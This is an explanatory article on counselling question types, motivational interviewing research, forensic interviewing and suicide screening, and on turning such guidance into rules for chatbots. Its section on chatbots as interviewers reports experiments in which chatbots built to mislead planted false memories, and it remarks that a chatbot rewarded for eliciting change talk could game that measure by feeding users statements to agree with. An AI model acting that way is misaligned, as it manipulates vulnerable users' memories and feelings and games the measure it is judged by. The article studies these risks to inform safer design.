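# Open and closed questions in counselling, and their use as rules for AI chatbots that talk with distressed people

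## What counsellors are taught about questions, listening and assumptions

In counselling, an open question invites an answer in the person's own words ("What has this week been like?"), while a closed question asks for yes, no or a short fact ("Did you sleep?"). Counsellors in training learn to prefer open questions, to reflect back what they have heard before asking for more, and not to assume they already know what a person feels or needs. This guidance is decades old and was developed for conversations between two people in a room. It is now also applied to chatbots built on large language models, because many people describe their distress to them and the companies that run them have to decide how they should reply.

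### Where the guidance comes from

Much of what counsellors are taught goes back to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who with his students pioneered person-centred counselling in the 1950s and 1960s. Rogers held that clients change when the counsellor is genuine and warm, accepts them without conditions and understands accurately how they see things. On that view, listening is most of what a counsellor does. Microskills training, which Allen Ivey and colleagues developed in the United States from the 1960s, turned this attitude into skills that a course could teach. Students practised one small behaviour at a time, such as asking an open question or paraphrasing, and watched themselves on video.

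The most closely specified modern version is motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that helps people voice their own reasons for change. In *MI and Psychotherapy* (2012), its founder, William Miller, wrote that it "shares most of its genes with Carl Rogers". *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (Miller, 2023) gives the fuller history. In one of Miller's early trials of treatments for problem drinking, the empathy of the nine therapists strongly predicted how their clients fared, while none of the behavioural techniques being compared did better than the others. In 1982, a group of therapists in Norway kept interrupting Miller's role-played demonstrations to ask why he had asked a particular question or reflected a particular remark. His answers became a paper in 1983. He and the psychologist Stephen Rollnick followed it with a book in 1991, which reached its fourth edition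 in 2023.

MI began as a way to counsel people about their drinking, and an MI counsellor is usually steering towards a change. A person in grief may have nothing to change, so the listening skills carry over to them more easily than the steering does. In their early workshops, Miller and Rollnick taught techniques and were disappointed to see trainees use them as if to trick clients into changing: "The words were there, but the music was wrong." They have since taught an underlying attitude alongside the techniques. This makes MI harder to turn into rules, because the words are the part that a rule can specify.

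### Open, closed and leading questions

Miller and Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing, define an open question as one that gives the client "broad latitude and choice in how to respond" (*Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms*, 2012). *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (Lundahl and Burke, 2025) pairs closed and open questions on the same topic, such as the closed "Do you enjoy reading?" and the open "What do you like to do in your free time?"

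The first word of a question doesn't reliably show whether it is open or closed. "How often do you use meth?" begins like an open question, but a number answers it, and Kraybill (2025), in the trainee handout *Motivational Interviewing*, rightly lists it as closed. The same handout lists as open a request for permission that begins "Would it be all right if", although the natural answer is yes. "Tell me about last night" is grammatically a command, but MI teachers count it as an open question because of the kind of answer it invites. Other cases are arguable. *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (SAMHSA, 2019), a chapter in a manual for addiction counsellors from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, classifies "How important is it for you to…?" as open, though "very" would be a complete reply.

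A leading question is one whose wording suggests an answer or assumes something the person has not said. "You must feel guilty about that, don't you?" suggests an answer. "How long have you been depressed?" assumes the person is depressed. Open questions can also be leading. "What made you so angry with her?" allows many answers, but a person who was never angry has to contradict the counsellor before giving their own account.

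The motivational interviewing (MI) glossary has no entry for leading questions, but it defines evocative questions as open questions to which the natural answer is change talk, meaning anything a client says in favour of changing. MI counsellors therefore deliberately encourage a particular kind of answer, and it takes some care to distinguish this from leading the client. In an example from Lundahl and Burke, the interviewer asks a client, "Do you want to get angry less?" When the client says yes, the interviewer asks what benefits the client hopes for from being angry less often. The second question would be leading if put to a stranger, but here it builds on what the client has said. Whether a question is leading therefore depends on the conversation before it as well as its wording.

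### Reflections, affirmations and summaries

A reflection restates what the person said or seems to mean. A simple reflection stays close to the person's words, while a complex one adds a guess about something the person hasn't said. Lundahl and Burke imagine a client on a court-ordered programme who doubts they can do everything the court asks. "You are unsure if you can get everything done" is a simple reflection. "You feel overwhelmed by all that is being asked of you" is complex, because the client has not mentioned feeling overwhelmed.

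Trainees are taught not to assume, but also to tell people what they feel. In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, the opening chapter of their fourth edition, Miller and Rollnick (2023) ask for a beginner's mind, "not assuming you already know what's happening and what's needed". Motivational interviewing (MI) reconciles the two by treating a complex reflection as a guess that the client can correct. SAMHSA gives the example of a client who says, "I drink because I am lonely." The counsellor thinks of several things "lonely" might mean, such as a dead spouse, trouble making friends, or having nothing to say to one's family. Using the client's earlier remarks, the counsellor picks the likeliest meaning, says it ("You drink because it is hard for you to make friends") and waits. If the client carries on and adds to it, the guess was probably near enough. Otherwise, the counsellor tries another.

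Counsellors can make guesses about a client, within reason. Lundahl and Burke report from experience that a sincere but wrong guess does no harm, because clients tend to correct it gently and both people end up with a clearer understanding. They also give an example of a guess that goes too far, in which the counsellor traces the client's feelings about the court back to being the last child picked for kickball at school.

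In speech, a falling tone at the end marks a reflection as a statement. Kraybill has trainees say "You don't have any concerns about your smoking" twice, once with a rising tone and once with a falling one. The rising version is a closed question and can sound like disbelief. In writing, only the punctuation distinguishes the two.

Counsellors can't reflect everything a client says, so reflecting also involves choosing. Suppose a smoker says that cigarettes are a comfort and that their cough is getting worse. The remark about the cough is change talk, and the remark about comfort is sustain talk, which is anything a client says in favour of staying as they are. An MI counsellor might reflect only the cough, or might use a double-sided reflection, which joins both halves with "and" and puts the cough last. Either choice steers the conversation, even if the counsellor seems only to be repeating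 the client. The cough goes last on the theory that people pick up whatever they heard most recently, an ordering that Lundahl and Burke offer as clinical wisdom and encourage readers to try.

Affirmations name something good that the counsellor has noticed: "You got discouraged last week but kept going to your AA meetings." Trainees learn to build them around "you" and to avoid "I'm proud of you", which turns attention to the counsellor. Kraybill adds that praise puts the speaker one step above the listener, and whoever gives praise can also withhold it.

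A summary gathers several things the person has said into one short statement, and a good one ends by asking what is missing. A counsellor might say, "You've moved house, your sister isn't speaking to you and you're dreading Christmas. What have I left out?" The closing question matters because the counsellor has again chosen what to include. Open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries are together called OARS, which most motivational interviewing courses teach early.

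### Two reflections to each question

SAMHSA advises counsellors to ask one open question and follow it with two or more reflections. This advice is based on the reflection-to-question ratio, the number of reflections in a conversation divided by the number of questions. The *MITI Metrics Guide* from Lyssn, a company that sells software for scoring counselling sessions, also gives two to one as the threshold for "good" practice, and one to one for "fair". These thresholds come from the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code, the standard scheme for scoring how well a counsellor practises MI.

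The two-to-one ratio of reflections to questions is a teaching convention. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) point out in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI for veterinary practice, that the MITI thresholds came from expert agreement, not empirical research. Lundahl and Burke tell counsellors to reflect more than they ask but call the precise ratio "dynamic". In SAMHSA's own model conversation, a counsellor talks with Jerry, a man whose wife thinks he drinks too much. By the labels printed beside each line, the counsellor makes eight reflections and asks five open questions. That ratio of 1.6 to one is below the target, yet the conversation reads well. SAMHSA does cite research linking higher ratios to better outcomes, but such a finding supports more reflecting in general, not a specific ratio of two to one.

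### The traps

The question-and-answer trap is one of several ways, named in MI teaching, that a well-meant conversation can go wrong. The counsellor wants information, the client supplies it in short pieces, and within a few minutes the conversation has become an interview. SAMHSA compares the feeling to interrogation. Closed questions lead to the trap fastest, because each short answer leaves the counsellor to think of another question. Clients may also start looking for the right answer. The trap is the main reason trainees hear so many warnings about runs of closed questions. A single closed question is harmless and often necessary, for instance in a screening form or when a counsellor has to ask directly about suicide. In their glossary, Miller and Rollnick define the trap as asking too many questions, without specifying which kind, so asking six open questions in a row also counts.

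Counsellors fall into the premature focus trap when they settle on a problem and start solving it before they and the client have a working relationship or have agreed what the problem is. SAMHSA gives the example of a counsellor intent on admitting someone to an inpatient programme when that person came to talk about something else. This leads to discord, which the counsellor may well interpret as stubbornness in the client.

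In the labelling trap, the counsellor and client struggle over a label. Late in the model conversation, Jerry says that he doesn't think he is an alcoholic. The counsellor doesn't argue, and reflects his underlying worry that he may be overdoing things and hurting himself and his marriage. SAMHSA then gives a second version, in which the counsellor proposes a full assessment to find out whether Jerry is an alcoholic. Jerry says that this is not what he came for and that he doubts counselling will help. Even if the second counsellor was right about the diagnosis, it would have made no difference, because Jerry was already about to give up on counselling.

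In the expert trap, the counsellor takes on the role of the person with the best answers and lets the client see it. The trap is hard to avoid because people often come for answers and professionals often have useful knowledge. But MI teachers argue that clients also have knowledge the counsellor needs. The client knows what they have already tried, what they can afford and what they would never do, and a counsellor who hasn't asked will keep recommending things the client has to turn down.

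### The fixing reflex, and how to give advice

Most of these traps stem from the helper's urge to solve a problem before understanding it, which MI writers now call the fixing reflex and used to call the righting reflex. In their glossary, Miller and Rollnick describe it as a natural desire to set things right and prevent harm. Psychwire, a training site for clinicians, retells Rollnick's example of a mother who watches her child struggle with a puzzle and reaches over to finish it.

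The usual explanation for why trying to fix a client's problem fails is that the client is ambivalent. Someone who half wants to stop drinking has reasons both for and against stopping. When a counsellor argues for it, the client argues against it, and becomes more attached to that position each time. This explanation fits less well when a person is in pain and has no decision to make. The more likely risk then is that the helper solves the wrong problem, or a smaller one, and the person is too polite to correct them.

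Counsellors can still give advice, using a procedure called ask-provide-ask, which Gates and colleagues set out step by step. The counsellor first asks what the person already knows or wants to know, listens for what is worth adding, and then asks permission to add it. If the person agrees, the counsellor gives the information plainly and without pressure, then asks what they make of it. If the person declines, the counsellor can ask about that instead. With someone sleeping badly after a death in the family, the counsellor might start with "What have you found out so far about sleep and grief?" Some minutes later, the counsellor might ask, "Would you like to hear what tends to help?" and, after one or two suggestions, "How does that fit with your nights?"

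Lundahl and Burke call the same thing ask-offer-ask (an older name is elicit-provide-elicit) and suggest spending 80% of the time on the first ask, 10% on getting permission and giving the advice, and 10% on the reaction. They say the proportions are untested. Kraybill's handout tells trainees to keep the information small, use everyday language and acknowledge that the person is free to ignore it. The handout also says that expressing concern is all right and "sometimes imperative", which a nervous reader of MI could miss.

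### One conversation, twice

An invented client, Nadia, opens the same way both times. She says that her mother moved in a month ago, that everything has been too much since, and that she shouted at her son again last night.

In the first version, the counsellor asks, "Are you sleeping?" (closed question), and Nadia says not much. The counsellor asks, "Is your mother ill?" (closed question), and Nadia says her mother broke her hip. The counsellor then asks, "Have you looked into respite care?" This closed question contains a suggestion and is the first sign of the fixing reflex. Nadia says they can't afford it. "This sounds like carer burnout," says the counsellor (labelling). "You need an hour to yourself every day, and your doctor can put you in touch with a carers' service." Here the counsellor is acting as the expert and giving advice without permission. It is also premature focus, because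 the counsellor chose the problem. Nadia says she'll look into it. The counsellor has learned three facts, and the son has not come up again.

In the second version the counsellor begins, "It's been too much since your mother came, and last night your son got the worst of it" (simple reflection), then asks, "What are the evenings like?" (open question). Nadia says she is up half the night with her mother, works all day and has nothing left by seven. Her nine-year-old son has started eating in his room. The counsellor replies, "So by the time he sees you, there's nothing left" (simple reflection), "and it hurts that he keeps out of your way" (complex reflection, since Nadia has not mentioned hurt).

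Nadia says it isn't that. It frightens her, she says, because her own mother used to shout and she used to hide upstairs. The counsellor replies, "You're afraid of becoming to him what she was to you" (complex reflection). Nadia says yes, then is quiet for a while. "You saw him going to his room and you understood why" (affirmation). "You're worn out, you're looking after the person who used to scare you, and you want it to be different for him. What have I left out?" (summary, ending in an open question). Nadia says only that she'd like bedtime back. She tries to read to him but falls asleep before he does. "Bedtime is where you'd start" (simple reflection). "Would you like to hear what some other parents have done about that?" (closed question, asking permission). Nadia has already told the counsellor what she has tried, so the first step of ask-provide-ask is done.

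Counting the summary as a reflection, that makes six reflections and three questions. The most useful reflection was a wrong one, because Nadia brought up her childhood to correct it. Asking about her childhood at the start would have been strange. An invented conversation can't show that the second way works better, and the advice in the first was not foolish. Nadia may need the carers' service, and a real client in her position might have wanted the phone number straight away. If Nadia had hinted that she wanted to die, the second counsellor would have been wrong to carry on this way. Counsellors are taught to respond to such a hint with a direct risk question, which asks plainly about suicide, self-harm or immediate danger and is usually closed.

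### Distress in conversations with chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, around 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

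Even small shares of ChatGPT's users amount to many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the weekly numbers at 1.2 million people for the suicide indicators and 560,000 for psychosis or mania, which implies about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the user count had passed 900 million by February 2026. If the share of users with suicide indicators held steady, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

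OpenAI warns that these numbers may change materially as its methods improve, and explains that any system for detecting something so rare must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The numbers also cover only severe distress. Nadia, typing the same opening words into a chatbot at midnight, would fall into none of the three groups. The number of people who bring that ordinary kind of distress to a chatbot must be larger, but OpenAI's figures don't show by how much.

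A chatbot's reply to Nadia depends partly on its training and partly on its system prompt, a block of written instructions that the company running the chatbot places ahead of the conversation. The user does not normally see the system prompt, but the language model processes it along with the user's messages each time it replies. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out topics or lay down a procedure, all in ordinary sentences, and changing it takes minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer. Counselling guidance is also written in ordinary sentences, so a developer could paste in SAMHSA's line about one open question and two reflections unchanged, though the model might not comply. SAMHSA also wrote that line for people who would go on to practise it, and Kraybill tells trainees that competence in MI takes coaching and expert feedback from someone who has watched them work.

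## What open, closed and leading questions do to answers

A developer who wants a chatbot to follow counselling guidance has to decide which parts should become rules. A counsellor who usually prefers open questions can ask other kinds when open ones don't suit the client. A chatbot rule applies to every reply, including those where it does harm, so it needs better evidence than a counsellor's habit does.

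Most of the evidence on open and closed questions comes from recorded motivational interviewing (MI) sessions, in which researchers counted what clients said after each kind of remark. The evidence on leading questions is stronger, because psychologists have run experiments in which they changed only the wording of a question.

### Counting what clients say next

In sequential analysis, researchers transcribe a session and split it into utterances, each a single complete thought. Coders label every utterance, for instance as an open question, a simple reflection or change talk. The researchers then calculate how often each kind of client utterance comes directly after a given kind of counsellor utterance.

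*Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) examined 92 sessions about alcohol, each with a college student required to attend after a drinking incident. The students replied directly to 1,827 open questions, and 741 of those replies (41%) were change talk. After closed questions, the figure was 23%. The rate across all counsellor remarks was about 30%, which is what each kind of remark would have produced if the kind made no difference.

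| What the counsellor had just said | Change talk next | Sustain talk next | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| Affirmation | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Simple reflection | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Complex reflection | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Closed question | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Information | 15% | 6% | 79% |

Students talked more about their drinking after open questions, both in favour of changing it (change talk) and against (sustain talk). Sustain talk followed open questions more often than it followed any other kind of remark. Among replies that weren't neutral, change talk made up 67% after open questions and 76% after closed ones. Closed questions mostly led to replies that had nothing to do with changing drinking, so they didn't push students into defending it.

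Some of this follows from what the counsellors asked about. The coding scheme's example of a closed question is "How many drinks did you have that night?", and answering with a number isn't an argument for or against change. The sessions also included an exercise on the pros and cons of alcohol. A counsellor who asks an open question about what someone likes about drinking should expect to hear sustain talk.

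Complex reflections did no better than simple ones, and Apodaca and colleagues suggest that trainers might spend less time teaching complex reflections. Chatbot developers have another reason to favour simple reflections, because a complex one contains a guess that may be wrong. Affirmations look best in the table, but their 5% for sustain talk represents eight replies out of 144.

### What the question points at

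Apodaca and colleagues' coding scheme did not distinguish between open questions such as "What worries you about your drinking?" and "What do you enjoy about drinking?" Coders in three Dutch studies did, noting whether each question or reflection pointed towards the change under discussion, away from it, both ways or at something else.

The largest study, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* (Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues, 2021), analysed 109 telephone coaching sessions with 24 heart patients who smoked or had just given up. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same method on 66 sessions with 14 patients with schizophrenia, who had relapsed after stopping their medication. *The Language of Change Among Individuals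 With Mild Intellectual Disability* (Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 35 sessions with four clients who were trying to cut down on or give up cannabis or alcohol. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of remarks followed by change talk, and the second is the share followed by sustain talk.

| Counsellor's remark | Smoking | Medication | Cannabis or alcohol, with intellectual disability |
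|---|---|---|---|
| Question towards change | 66% / 5% | 69% / 4% | 52% / 5% |
| Reflection towards change | 76% / 5% | 74% / 2% | 37% / 2% |
| Question away from change | 12% / 58% | 8% / 58% | 15% / 46% |
| Reflection away from change | 16% / 58% | 5% / 67% | 7% / 31% |

In the smoking study, the rate of change talk was 10 percentage points higher after a reflection about quitting than after a question about quitting. The gap between questions about quitting and questions about carrying on was 54 points. In all three studies, it made a large difference whether a remark was about changing or about carrying on. Reflections did not have a consistent advantage over questions, and among the clients with intellectual disability, change talk was more common after questions.

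The good result for affirmations didn't hold up well either. The Dutch researchers grouped affirmations with other supportive remarks, such as asking permission and stressing that the choice is the client's. Change talk followed 19% of these remarks in the smoking study, 11% in the study of clients with intellectual disability and 6% in the medication study. Dobber and colleagues had expected more and called the last figure surprising. An affirmation may still be worth making for its own sake, but these numbers are no reason for a developer to require one in every reply.

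The direction of a question probably matters more than whether it is open or closed, but this is an inference across studies. Apodaca and colleagues recorded the form of each question but not its direction, while the Dutch teams recorded direction but grouped open and closed questions together. As a result, we can't tell from any of the four studies whether "Do you want to quit?" does worse than "Why might you want to quit?"

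The finding is a little trivial, because people tend to answer the question they are asked. But a rule about the form of questions doesn't account for this. A chatbot instructed to ask open questions could ask a lonely person every night what the worst thing about being alone is, and it would be following the instruction each time.

Forbidding questions that invite sustain talk would be going too far. One woman in the smoking study had stopped after her heart attack but still took an occasional puff. She told the coach that she had never had a proper last cigarette, and that smoking had been a "pal" when she was under stress. The coach reflected the friendship back to her without arguing: "You had those moments together." Later, after the coach had explained what nicotine does to blood vessels, the woman said smoking had been "a friend in my mind, but not for my body". The coach would have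 had little to work with if the woman had talked only about her reasons for quitting.

### Why the counts don't show cause

Counsellors tend to reflect a wish to quit when the client has just voiced one, and a client who is already talking about quitting may continue whatever the counsellor says. Some of the 76% in the smoking study must come from clients like this. *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion*, a study of dietary change, cites sequential analyses in which counsellors' techniques drew out client responses more strongly than the other way round. That makes it less likely that counsellors were merely following their clients, but some clients might still have said the same thing without the technique.

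The percentages also come from few people. The smoking study contains more than 8,000 patient statements, but they come from 24 patients, and one of the four coaches led 72 of the 109 sessions. The study by Gosens and colleagues had only four clients, so one talkative person could shift the result. All of these researchers also looked only at the next utterance, so someone who thought a question over and answered it properly five minutes later would count as having given a neutral reply.

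Change talk doesn't have to be in the client's own words, which is the most awkward problem for a rule-writer. Gosens and colleagues give an example in which the therapist tells a client, at some length, that she knows what she wants and that she wants to stop smoking weed completely. The client says "Yes", and the researchers list this as an expression of her desire to change. Some clients with intellectual disability do need help finding words, but a person who wants to please the therapist or end the session would also say yes.

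In the medication study, one therapist asked the leading question, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" Dobber and colleagues judged the change talk in that case to be artificial and discounted it when they looked for what had helped the patient, but a simple count would include it. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for the amount of change talk it drew from users, the easiest way for it to score well would be to suggest statements for users to agree with.

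Dobber and colleagues list the usual criteria for a causal claim and say that they established only one, the order in time. To learn whether open questions cause fuller answers, researchers would have to randomly assign the form of the question. This is hard for a counsellor to do mid-conversation but much easier for a chatbot, which could ask half its users an everyday question in open form and the other half the same question in closed form.

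### From talk to outcomes

Change talk is of interest mainly because, in MI theory, it leads to change. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested this by combining 36 studies, mostly about alcohol or drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

Counsellors who used more MI skills heard more change talk (a correlation of .55) and more sustain talk (.40). These figures are inflated because longer sessions contain more of everything. When the researchers used proportions instead, the correlation between MI-consistent skill and the share of change talk fell to .11. The share of change talk had a correlation of −.16 with the problem behaviour at follow-up, meaning that clients who leaned towards change tended to do less of it later, for example by drinking less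 or using fewer drugs. Both links are real but weak. Even if both were causal, the counsellor's skill would have an effect of only about .02 on the client's behaviour by this route (.11 multiplied by .16). Magill and colleagues conclude that the theory must leave out some of what happens in sessions.

The amount of change talk did not by itself predict outcomes (−.01), but more sustain talk predicted worse outcomes (.19). This doesn't mean counsellors should stop clients from voicing sustain talk, because clients who are less ready to change presumably voice more of it and also change less. Magill and colleagues say they don't want counsellors to avoid it.

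In the same meta-analysis, the ratio of reflections to questions had a correlation of .03 with the share of change talk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is therefore little reason to make the two-to-one target a rule for chatbots. Reflections may still be useful. The counsellors in these trials were well trained and closely supervised, so few of them are likely to have held a conversation without any reflections, as a chatbot might.

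The same narrow range probably explains why ratings of the counsellor's empathy did not predict how clients fared, although empathy had done so in Miller's early drinking trial. Magill and colleagues point out that nearly all the counsellors they could study scored well on empathy, which leaves little variation to relate to outcomes. They recommend studying empathy in ordinary services.

The most authoritative recent review of MI as a whole is *Motivational interviewing for substance use reduction* (Schwenker, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023), published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. According to Cochrane's *Review Update*, MI may reduce substance use for a short time compared with doing nothing, and the reviewers' confidence in the evidence ranges from moderate to none. This is weak support for the full treatment delivered by trained people, and a developer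 is proposing to use only parts of it.

The developer is also moving those parts from speech to text. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language*, randomly assigned 150 university students to discuss cannabis with a human interviewer, either in person or through instant messages from the next room. Interviews in both groups followed the same script, which called for at least two reflections after each question. Unlike an ordinary MI counsellor, the interviewer stayed neutral about whether the student should use less.

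Students said more in person than they typed, but the two groups produced similar amounts of change talk once the researchers allowed for length. In the face-to-face group, stronger change talk was associated with somewhat less cannabis use two months later, though this could have been chance (p = .08). The typed group showed no such tendency, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Llanes and colleagues conclude that text can draw out the same kind of language, but that this language may predict later behaviour less well. About a third of the students had never used cannabis, so the result may not apply to people with a serious habit.

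All of this research also concerns people with a behaviour to change. For someone who is grieving, the nearest relevant finding is that 70% of the replies to closed questions in Apodaca and colleagues' study did not address the main subject. This supports open questions as a sensible default, which is roughly what a counsellor would have advised without the data.

### Leading questions and witnesses

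Psychologists who study witnesses can show people an event, so unlike psychotherapy researchers, they know what the right answers are. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked a second group the same question with the word "hit", and didn't ask a third group about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether there had been any broken glass. There hadn't, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the third group.

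Because Loftus and Palmer assigned the wording at random, the difference can't be due to the kind of student who got each question. The question "How fast were the cars going when they smashed into each other?" also doesn't mention glass. The students took in the suggestion of a violent crash and later filled in details to match.

Even changing one word can affect answers. Loftus and Guido Zanni found in *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975) that people were more likely to report a broken headlight that wasn't in the film when asked "Did you see the broken headlight?" than when asked "Did you see a broken headlight?" Both questions are closed, but only the first implies that there was one.

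Children may answer a closed question even when they don't know the answer. In *Interviewing Children and Adults* (2001), Amanda Waterman, Mark Blades and Christopher Spencer included some questions that couldn't be answered from what the interviewees had witnessed. Children were good at saying they didn't know when these questions began with a word like "what" or "who", but they often answered yes or no when the question allowed it.

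Findings like these changed how police officers and social workers question children who may have been abused. The best-studied method is the protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The interviewer starts with an open invitation, such as "Tell me everything that happened", then invites the child to say more about something they have mentioned, as in "You said he came into the kitchen. Tell me about that." The interviewer asks about who, where and when later, and offers a choice of answers only at the end, if something essential is still missing. The interviewer should never introduce a detail that the child hasn't given.

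Michael Lamb and colleagues reviewed the research on this protocol in *A Structured Forensic Interview Protocol Improves the Quality and Informativeness of Investigative Interviews with Children* (2007). Interviewers who used it gave at least three times as many open prompts as those who didn't, and about half as many prompts that offered options or suggested an answer. The reasoning is that children have to search their own memory to answer an open prompt, but can answer a question with options by recognising or picking one, even if they remember nothing.

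The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from staged events, because in real cases nobody has an independent record to compare with the child's account. Young children in particular tend to answer open invitations briefly and leave things out, so the protocol keeps more pointed questions in reserve rather than banning them. A rule for chatbots could copy this order by letting the chatbot ask closed questions about something the user has already raised, while being much stricter about questions that bring in something new.

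### A chatbot as the interviewer

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, tested what happens when a chatbot asks the misleading questions. They showed 200 people a video of a robbery and divided them into four groups. One group answered a written survey, one talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and one talked to a chatbot that ran on a large language model. All three got questions that included five misleading ones. A question of this kind might ask where the robbers parked if they had come on foot. The fourth group, the control, had no interview.

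The researchers then tested everyone's memory of the video. People who had talked to the language-model chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. They were misled in 36.4% of their responses to that chatbot. A week later, the number of false memories in the language-model group had not fallen, and the group was still more confident in them than the control group was in its own false memories.

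The comparison with the survey is the most useful one for a rule-writer, because both groups faced the same misleading questions. The language-model chatbot also responded to people's answers. The researchers had instructed it to agree with the answers and elaborate on them, so anyone who accepted a false detail had it confirmed straight away. A warm, attentive chatbot that reflects what people tell it could do the same by accident. If a user goes along with an assumption in one of its questions, the chatbot may reflect it back as though the user had thought of it.

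*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), a follow-up by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, tested statements instead of questions. Its 180 participants read an article and then either did nothing more, read a summary of it, or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and some of the chatbots included false information. The misleading summary gave people false memories, and the misleading chatbot gave them significantly more. So a chatbot can alter what people remember without asking anything, and a rule that covered only questions would miss part of the problem.

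In both experiments, the researchers built the chatbots to mislead, so the results show how much influence a leading chatbot can have, not how often the chatbots people use today ask leading questions. The experiments also asked about details of a video or an article, which participants had little reason to care about. People know more about their own marriage than about a stranger's robbery, and would be quicker to object to a mistake. But there is no recording to check how someone felt last spring, and a person who is confused about their feelings may want a chatbot to tell them what they feel.

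### What is ready to become a rule

The best-supported rule is that a chatbot shouldn't assume anything the user hasn't said when it asks a question, open or closed. The rule should also cover another kind of leading question, the kind that invites a no, such as "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?"

This rule is difficult to apply to complex reflections. Lundahl and Burke consider wrong guesses harmless because clients correct them, as Nadia did when the counsellor suggested that she was hurt. But in the 2024 chatbot experiment, participants accepted a false detail in more than a third of responses, even though they had seen the video themselves. Counsellors' experience may also be misleading, because a counsellor can notice a wrong guess only when the client corrects it.

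Letting the chatbot guess would be more reasonable than banning guesses, given how useful Nadia's correction was. But the chatbot should make clear that it is guessing, and it shouldn't build on the guess until the user has confirmed it in more than a word. If Nadia had answered only "I suppose", the chatbot could ask what it is like when her son goes to his room, but not how long she had been feeling hurt.

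A chatbot can ask open questions by default and closed questions when it needs a fact or permission. Forensic interviewers settled on much the same rule with far better evidence, although their aim was to get an accurate account, not to comfort the person. Even for counsellors, research on motivational interviewing doesn't support stricter rules, such as requiring two reflections for each question or an affirmation in every reply.

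## When to ask directly about suicide and danger

A chatbot that asked only open questions could talk with Nadia for an hour without learning whether she was safe. Suppose she wrote that her family would be better off without her. "What has this week been like?" is a good open question, but she could answer it without saying whether she was thinking of suicide. Counsellors learn to respond to a statement like hers by asking directly about suicide.

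A direct question names what it is about, and it can still be open. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), guidance for mental health practitioners, suggests asking, "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" A chatbot therefore has to name the suicide or danger it is asking about, but it needs a closed question only when it needs a yes or no quickly.

### Crisis lines ask everyone

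The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) says that counsellors at the 988 Lifeline, the national crisis line in the United States, must ask about suicide in every conversation. Its companion guide, the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, gives two required questions: "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?" and "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors should ask them within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation, because they need to know whether an attempt is already under way before continuing. They can reword the questions as long as they learn the same things. Asking about the past few days also helps someone who isn't yet ready to talk about today.

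The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used structured screen, is just as plain. In its short version, the interviewer asks about five kinds of suicidal thought in order of severity, then about suicidal behaviour.

NHS England also advises practitioners to be direct, but warns them against checklists and closed questions. It accepts that they will often ask specific questions about suicidal thoughts, intent and plans, but only as part of a wider conversation. In *Helping patients stay safe from suicide*, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) tells family doctors to ask "directly but calmly".

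Some of this difference comes from the jobs themselves. A mental health practitioner may have the patient's notes and another appointment next week, while a crisis counsellor is talking to a stranger who could hang up. A chatbot's position is closer to the crisis counsellor's, since it may know little about the user and can't count on another message. That is a reason for it to ask a closed question first and an open one straight afterwards.

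It is less clear that a chatbot should ask everyone. The 988 Lifeline justifies its rule by noting that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that a company offers as crisis support, but not to a general-purpose one that someone has opened for help with a spreadsheet. It is more sensible for a general-purpose chatbot to wait for a hint from the user before asking.

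### Asking without scoring

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, objects to particular uses of suicide risk assessment, though it is often cited as opposing the practice altogether. NICE's *Self-harm* (2024) tells staff not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Staff should instead focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

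According to Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm* (2022), NICE wants family doctors to ask about thoughts of self-harm or suicide, where appropriate, during consultations and medicines reviews.

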